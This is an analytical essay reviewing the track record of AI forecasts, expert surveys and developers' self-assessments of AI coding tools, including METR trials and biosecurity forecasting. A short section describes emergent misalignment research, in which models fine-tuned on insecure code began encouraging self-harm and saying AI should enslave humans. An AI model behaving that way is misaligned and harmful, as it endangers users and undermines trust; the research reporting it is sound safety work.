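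Some of these forecasts were worse than others. If the September result holds up, the experts who said 60% by 2040 were right to think it more likely than not, and their Brier score on the question is 0.16. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, which would score about 0.86. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, dismissed that forecast as "pure fantasy".

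The researchers' 2054 estimate now looks about 28 years too late, but it doesn't show how sure they were. Someone whose median was 2054 might have given a solution by 2026 a 10% chance, which would make it an unremarkable surprise, or a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would have been badly overconfident. Surveying many researchers doesn't help, because a single event tested all of them at once, much as the 2008 crash tested all of the finance executives. The wording of the question and the choice of respondents may also have affected the estimate.

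A review written in late 2026 will tend to make forecasters look too cautious, because a milestone forecast for 2030 may already have been reached, showing that the forecast was too slow, but no one can show that it was too fast until 2030 has passed. Surveys whose questions all came due on the same date, such as AI Digest's, are therefore a fairer guide to which way forecasters err. The misses on mathematics were very large, and this bias doesn't explain them away.

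### Forecasters who graded themselves

Some forecasters have published reviews of their own predictions. One of the most detailed concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared it with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. For example, if a benchmark score took twelve months to rise as far as it did in six months of the scenario, the pace would be 50%.

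Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75% as more data came in. The February figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse measures, although both gave more flattering results.

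The choice of which predicted curve to use mattered even more. The forecasters behind the scenario had published an incorrect graph of how quickly AI systems would come to handle longer coding tasks. Actual progress was 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the curve their model should have produced, but only 66% when measured against the curve they published. Both comparisons are informative, since the first tests the model and the second tests the forecast the public saw.

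*AI 2027* was too fast on some points and too slow on others. It had AI systems scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It had OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was about $20 billion. These results don't show whether its authors were overconfident, because a scenario describes a single course of events. According to Todd, the scenario showed the course its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Judging their calibration would require the probabilities they gave to faster and slower progress.

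Todd did give ranges, so that review bears on calibration. Of five formal forecasts made for the expert panel, three were on course to end within Todd's intervals, and two were much too slow. On FrontierMath, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Five forecasts are too few to show that Todd's intervals were too narrow. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's intervals would still contain three or fewer of five independent outcomes about 26% of the time.

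Todd's explanation of the errors is more useful than the score. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast results halfway between the old trend and the new one, which may have been a reasonable bet, but the faster trend continued. Todd also admits to misreading how benchmark scores grow. When a low score is rising exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

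The AI Futures Project soon had another error to explain. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its forecasts had moved only slightly and that better models and evidence had made its researchers "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was doing some of the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

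In August, Kokotajlo expected faster AI progress than any of his co-authors, and gave a 50% chance that an AI system would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. Their forecasts had changed sharply by November, when all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

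To their credit, they had written down a probability that could embarrass them, and they reported that it had. But METR's figure is an estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the estimate is about right, their model probably gave too low a probability to AI speeding up so soon. If it is too high, they may have overreacted. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to arrive at their new dates, and most pointed to 2027 or early 2028. But several of the methods relied on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used separate data. The end of 2027 will provide a clear test.

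Other forecasters have changed direction together too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have given several dates for the arrival of AGI. During 2025, everyone who changed their dates except Todd moved them later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the leading forecaster Peter Wildeford. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The comparison is rough because people defined AGI differently and the author had to estimate some of their ranges.

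*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that all five types of experts it covered had brought their AGI estimates forward in recent years. It did not consider any of their forecasts especially reliable. People who see the same news should often move in the same direction, so this shared shift doesn't prove that they were copying one another. But ten forecasters who agree may provide little more information than one of them would alone.

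### Forecasts that ran too fast

AI researchers have a longer history of predicting progress too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. All three won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so even leading researchers made this error.

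The catalogue contains only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such predictions come true. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) also includes successes. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded 5 of the 11 forecasts listed, and only one had come true, the forecast that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The superforecasters of 2022 had given that result a 2.3% chance. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

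A hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, because the website picks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones. The grades also depend on the judge. AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered their own prediction, that AI systems would function more like employees in 2025, fairly accurate. The two predictions are worded differently, but both concern 2025 and much the same products.

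Todd is less critical of the heads of AI companies, and judges that over 18 months they were only slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. They could still score poorly on meeting deadlines, since a prediction that comes true three months late has failed. Whether the delay matters depends on what the forecast is for. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs to know the decade, while a government that must pass a law before a certain kind of AI exists may need to know the year.

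Forecasts about politics and culture have also tended to predict more change than has occurred. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) correctly predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then act as agents. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed its claims and found that the technical ones had mostly held up, but most of the social ones had not. Kokotajlo had expected a surge in AI propaganda, AI systems that changed people's political opinions, and an internet divided into separate ideological zones. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China brings its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but in reality several Chinese companies still compete independently.

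Nardo suggests that extending steady trends works for forecasting technical progress but not politics. The AI Digest survey's results on public concern fit this explanation, but its results on revenue don't, because extending the trend gave far too low a figure. If Nardo is right, a good record of forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence that someone can forecast how governments will respond to AI or whether the public will turn against it.

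### Who chose the questions and kept the score

Few of these records were compiled by disinterested outsiders. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest helped Epoch AI write its analysis of the AI Digest survey, and about half of the survey's questions were about benchmarks related to the automation of AI research, the central subject of *AI 2027*. Todd and the *AI 2027* team graded their own forecasts. The choice of questions also matters, because the survey's respondents would have looked well informed if it had asked only about benchmarks and poorly informed if it had asked only about revenue and public opinion.

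Analysts can disagree about how accurate past AI forecasts were. When an outside analyst concluded that Metaculus had done little better than chance on yes-or-no AI questions, Metaculus replied that this was true only for a small subset of its questions or under a questionable assumption. Metaculus reviewed all 152 of its resolved AI questions and found that the forecasts were clearly better than chance, though Prieto notes that they were worse than the site's average across all subjects.

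A similar argument arose in 2026 over AI forecasting models. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench to compare such models with people, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024. It argued that the institute was therefore comparing improving models with people who had no chance to improve, and that the institute had to rely on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to want superforecasters to stay ahead, but its point about the 2024 forecasts is correct. A new contest in which people and models answer the same questions at the same time would settle the matter.

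## What can surveys of AI experts show?

Surveys can show how much AI experts disagree and how their opinions change. They are a much weaker guide to when AI will reach a given level, because the wording of a question can move the answer by decades. They also can't show whether the experts' confidence is justified, since most respondents have no record of scored forecasts and the events they are forecasting have never happened.

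### How a survey produces a date

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be possible rather than what companies would adopt.

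Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which gave that person's probability for every other year. They then averaged these probabilities across respondents for each year. The average reached 50% in 2047, which became the headline date.

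The average curve combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Suppose half the respondents were certain that such machines would arrive in 2030 and the other half were certain of 2100. The average would stay at 50% for 70 years and look like a very cautious forecast, although every respondent was certain. A wide average curve is therefore no evidence that individual experts avoid overprecision.

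### How far the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts deliberately asked the same question in different ways. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combined them with equal weight.

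The raw answers show the inconsistency more directly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and reports that the median respondent given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 20 years away, while the median respondent asked for the probability at 20 years gave only 30%.

An even larger gap appeared when the survey asked about jobs. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

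The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people may have read the question about occupations as one about adoption. Whatever the cause, the answers would not have differed so much if researchers had held a settled view of the date.

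Questions about catastrophe have a similar problem. In 2022 and again in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI systems, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random and the pattern appeared in both years.

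Readers can make the problem worse by quoting answers to only one version of the question. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for all tasks or all occupations. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations.

### Choices made after the answers are in

Adamczewski also tested the steps that turn survey answers into the headline result. The type of curve fitted to each respondent's answers hardly affected the overall result, though it sometimes misrepresented individuals. A gamma distribution can't always pass through three points, and one respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve.

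How the curves were combined mattered much more. If three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 75% for an early year, the mean is 30% but the median is 10%. If they give 40%, 95% and 99% for a later year, the mean is 78% and the median is 95%. Taking the median therefore tends to lower the early probabilities and raise the late ones, which makes the group look surer of the date. The table shows the years by which the combined probability reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

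| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of more flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Adamczewski preferred the analysis in the last row but had very low confidence that the median was a better choice than the mean. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. For chances of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. It failed on this survey because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can reduce the group's figure to zero.

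The 0% answers suggest poor calibration, because nobody has grounds for complete certainty about what machines will be able to do decades from now. Some respondents may have been rounding, but we can't tell from a recorded 0% whether the respondent was careless or overconfident.

None of these methods removes the disagreement. Combining both questions, Adamczewski found that a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. The second group's odds are more than 148 times the first group's. Some of that gap comes from the wording, since different people saw different versions. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs measures how precisely the survey estimated the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

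Changes over time are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly the same. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved only one year earlier in the first six years, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the original two gave answers similar to everyone else's, so most of the change was probably real.

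Comparisons between different surveys are less reliable. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted in those three years, but the questions also differed. The 2023 survey asked which pace would make researchers most optimistic, not which they favoured, and did not offer stopping as an option.

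### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. That response rate is normal for a survey that large, and well above the 4% in a similar one published in 2025. But the results can still be biased if people with certain opinions are more likely to reply.

AI Impacts tried to prevent researchers' level of worry about AI from affecting who opened its survey. It offered each person $50, sent several reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who began, 95% finished.

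Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Compared with the average person contacted, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66% and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Most of these characteristics had little connection with people's forecasts, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, so a fully representative survey might have produced a slightly earlier date.

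This check would miss people who declined to take part because of their opinions. The main suspicion is that people worried about AI were more willing to respond, which would have inflated the estimates of catastrophe. Those estimates drew wide press coverage and a critical article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or not at all, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was still 5%.

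That is a good answer to the charge that committed activists produced the result. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that researchers who find the whole subject silly tend to ignore such invitations. Grace shows that even if the 5% who dropped out had all been the least worried, the median would not have changed. The same test can't rescue the result from the 85% who never took part. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents would have done so, the majority would disappear:

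0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%.

A difference of nine percentage points between people who answer a survey and people who don't would not be surprising, so surveys give only weak support to the claim that *most* AI researchers see at least a 5% risk. They give much stronger support to the claim that many do, because that would be true even if the difference were far larger.

Grace also considers whether the survey might favour its funders, who include Open Philanthropy, and replies in part that, as far as Grace has observed, the team doesn't think about funders much when making decisions. This deserves as little weight as the doctors' reports that drug companies didn't affect them, because it is the same kind of evidence. The published questions and anonymised answers deserve more weight because critics can use them to check the work, and Adamczewski's reanalysis used them.

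Surveys of AI experts could have a selection bias even if everyone responded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be more likely to become AI researchers. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't reveal this bias, because both groups chose the field.

### Guessing what colleagues think

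In some surveys, experts predict each other's answers as well as giving their own views on AI. Suppose a group's median estimate of the chance that computers will one day have subjective experience is 50%, but its members guess that the median is only 30%.

These experts would be underestimating how open their peers are to the idea. Such mistakes can matter because someone who wrongly believes they are in a minority may keep quiet, and their silence misleads others. People might make these mistakes by judging their field from its most outspoken members or from the colleagues they know.

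But experts' guesses about their peers' opinions don't show how biased they think those peers are. An expert could guess the median exactly and still believe that wishful thinking lay behind everyone's answer except their own, or guess badly while being quite realistic about their own biases. To measure the blind spot, researchers have to ask respondents how prone to bias they and their peers are. An accurate guess also doesn't show whether the shared opinion is correct.

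In a related question, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Yet when respondents estimated the chance that it would arrive within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Some respondents probably underestimated how unusual their views were, but "not much" is too vague to show how many.

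The same 671 researchers also answered a question about concerns over future risks from AI, which came closer to having them judge other people's reasoning. More than half (55%) said people's concerns were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. Naive realism would lead them to explain disagreement this way, but they may also have been right, particularly if they had the general public in mind. The survey had no matching question about the errors behind their own views, so the answer can't reveal a double standard.

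### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by following the same people for three years. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the first results, lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

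Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for the AI Impacts survey, and wrote explanations of their forecasts. Many questions will resolve within a few years, so the institute can find out which members are accurate. However, LEAP selects prominent experts who are willing to answer every month, so their median forecast may not match that of AI researchers in general.

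One early result concerned three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that the survey had asked the experts a different question, namely what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. One expert might be sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 77% would choose one other scenario. That expert would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone would choose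 the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody would, and would also answer 23%. The published figure therefore can't be converted into a probability.

The writer titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute had already accepted an objection that its summary left out the words about the *best* match. The omission mattered because someone can choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three without believing that all of it has come true.

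The critic who first raised these points had a more basic complaint: even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. If so, the choices may have led experts to treat fast progress as normal. Rewording the report can't settle this, because the complaint is about the survey question. The institute could test it by giving a random half of the panel a more modest slow scenario. The result would also matter for the institute's later work, because *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports forecasts of life expectancy, economic growth and other outcomes that depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

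LEAP's newer forecasts also need careful reading, because their dates for AGI are conditional. In the April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a very good professional at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

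The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from a group don't combine exactly. The date is close to the 2047 from the AI Impacts survey, but the two don't confirm each other because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts included physical tasks and asked what would be feasible, while LEAP's forecasts depend on what its own members will say about a product on sale.

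In its next survey, the institute asked about less extreme disasters. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. These figures can't be compared with the 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, because the threshold for harm is much lower.

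### Why agreement is not calibration

LEAP found little difference between its groups of experts. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the idea that economists are more sceptical than industry staff. The agreement is only weak evidence that the shared view is right, since all four groups read much the same news and see the same benchmark results.

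Experts can also be wrong as a group. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics within 27 years. AI solved one in about three years.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whenever that was. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Grace later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their data therefore don't show that expertise is useless for predicting AI. The cluster at 15 to 25 years suggests that some people chose dates that felt a reasonable distance away. But it is weak evidence about researchers in general, because the sample is small and includes only predictions that people chose to publish.

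Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts, and machines that can do every task will arrive at most once. A reference class would help, but experts disagree about whether AI resembles electricity, earlier software or nothing before it. The nearest substitute is a forecaster's record on short-range questions. The AI Impacts surveys can't provide one for individuals, because each person estimated dates for only four of the 39 shorter-term tasks. LEAP can, and by 2028 it should show which of its members are calibrated about the next year or two of AI. It will still be a matter of judgement whether those members are also calibrated about 2050.

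## How well do safety researchers and developers judge their own work?

Some judgements about AI can be checked within months, whereas an expert's forecast for 2050 will take decades to check. Researchers can time a programming task done with an AI tool, or record what experts expect from an experiment before they see its results. In the few cases where researchers have compared judgements with outcomes in this way, experienced people often misjudged their own work or an experiment in their own field, sometimes by a wide margin.

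The cases here are much better evidence of error than of overconfidence or a bias blind spot, since a wrong guess isn't necessarily a sign of either.

### A trial of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

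The table converts the forecasts and results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the work | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers took longer with AI but believed, even after finishing the work, that it had saved them 20% of their time. The estimate of the slowdown is rough because there were so few developers, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers were off by 22 percentage points.

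The developers were much better at forecasting how long individual tasks would take than at judging the effect of the AI. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks done with AI allowed and 0.59 for the rest, so the developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. This doesn't show that they were calibrated, because the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were a third too short. To judge the AI's effect, a developer who finished a task in two hours had to imagine how long it would have taken otherwise, since nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken this as a sign that they were working faster.

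The misjudgement probably slowed the developers down. They could leave the AI off, so developers who knew when it would slow them down should have lost little time by having it available. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism about AI among five likely causes of the slowdown. Others include the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left less for AI to add, and the unreliability of the tools, whose suggestions developers accepted less than 44% of the time.

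In Moore and Healy's terms, the developers overestimated their own performance. The trial doesn't show whether they were also overprecise, because they gave single figures rather than ranges. The trial is also weak evidence of a blind spot. The outside experts had no work of their own to defend, knew how the trial would run, and stood to earn money for accuracy, yet they erred in the same direction as the developers and by more. According to Fortune, the result surprised Becker and Rush too. A widely shared belief that AI saves time explains all these errors more simply than self-flattery.

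### Newer tools and newer estimates

AI coding tools have changed greatly since that trial, and METR has tried to repeat it. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) gives these estimates, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
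| 10 of the same developers in the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers in the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The 18% saving among returning developers is close to the 20% that the original group thought they had saved months earlier, but it doesn't show that they were right, because they were using older tools. The interval around the 18% estimate also includes zero.

METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much AI helps, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If the tasks held back were the ones on which AI saves the most time, the experiment understated AI's benefit.

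That argument assumes developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Their reluctance to work without AI shows what they believe, but the first trial showed that they could be wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, gives the assumption some support. It estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. Developers may therefore be able to rank tasks by how much AI helps even when they misjudge the average benefit.

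In May, METR (2026) also published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. Someone can work faster without producing much more value if AI mainly helps them do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate chart for a minor result.

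The answers are hard to check. Answers to two of the questions should have been nearly equivalent but differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

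METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust the feeling of being faster, or they may have overcorrected, as the calibration experts in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study did. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favours the first explanation, which also reflects best on its staff. Their output wasn't measured, so their lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

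Some AI companies use similar staff surveys in their risk assessments. The survey's organisers recommend that AI companies put such questions to managers or productivity researchers, whom they expect to be less biased about the gains than the workers themselves. They may be right, but this needs testing too, because the economists in the first trial were less accurate than the developers doing the work.

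Researchers can also measure output instead of asking people. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about conciseness matters because AI can increase the amount of code without saving any time. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast, yet they took longer to finish.

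### Predicting a safety experiment

Safety researchers also need to predict how training will change an AI model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect called emergent misalignment. They gave AI models extra training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws. The models then began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by encouraging people to harm themselves or saying that AI should enslave humans.

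Before publishing their result on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues surveyed experts on what they would have expected. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reports that the responses showed the result was highly unexpected. Because the survey was done before publication, it is better evidence than later recollections, which hindsight bias could have distorted.

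The survey shows that experts lacked a good theory of how narrow training affects other behaviour. It is weaker evidence about their calibration, because surprise is not a probability estimate and they were all reacting to a single discovery. Finding a blind spot would have required asking them whether they expected to predict such results better than their colleagues.

Published examples of this kind probably make experts look worse than they are. Researchers have more reason to survey experts' predictions when a result is surprising than when it confirms what everyone thought. A fairer test would collect predictions for every experiment a laboratory planned over a year, including the routine ones.

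The size of the effect is also open to dispute. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual test found emergent misalignment even in a small model trained on several harmless datasets. Its authors read the answers and found that the test had counted some that didn't fit the definition of emergent misalignment. If the test overcounts, experts who had expected only a weak effect were less wrong than they appeared.

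### Predicting how much AI helps in a laboratory

Biologists and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written biology test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median respondent expected that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but it had already done so. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including this one. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk might already have risen part of the way to 1.5%.

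The overestimate concerns a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. It randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Beforehand, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

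| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The actual percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But chance doesn't explain the forecasters' errors. If AI had given each novice a 16% chance of success, as the median superforecaster expected, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 novices would have been less than 1%. If each novice's chance had been 27%, that probability would have been about one in a million.

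Much of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed with the internet alone, over four times the actual share, and their median forecasts imply a smaller proportional benefit from AI than the superforecasters' do. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard routine laboratory work is for a beginner, much as the people in Scopelliti and colleagues' experiment seemed to forget that others shared their experience of a task. But with only 17 virologists, the gap between them and the other respondents was not statistically significant.

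The forecasts don't measure a blind spot, and they are a poor test of overprecision, a person's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. The respondents did give ranges as well as single figures, but all 12 questions that Parry and colleagues scored depended on the same trial.

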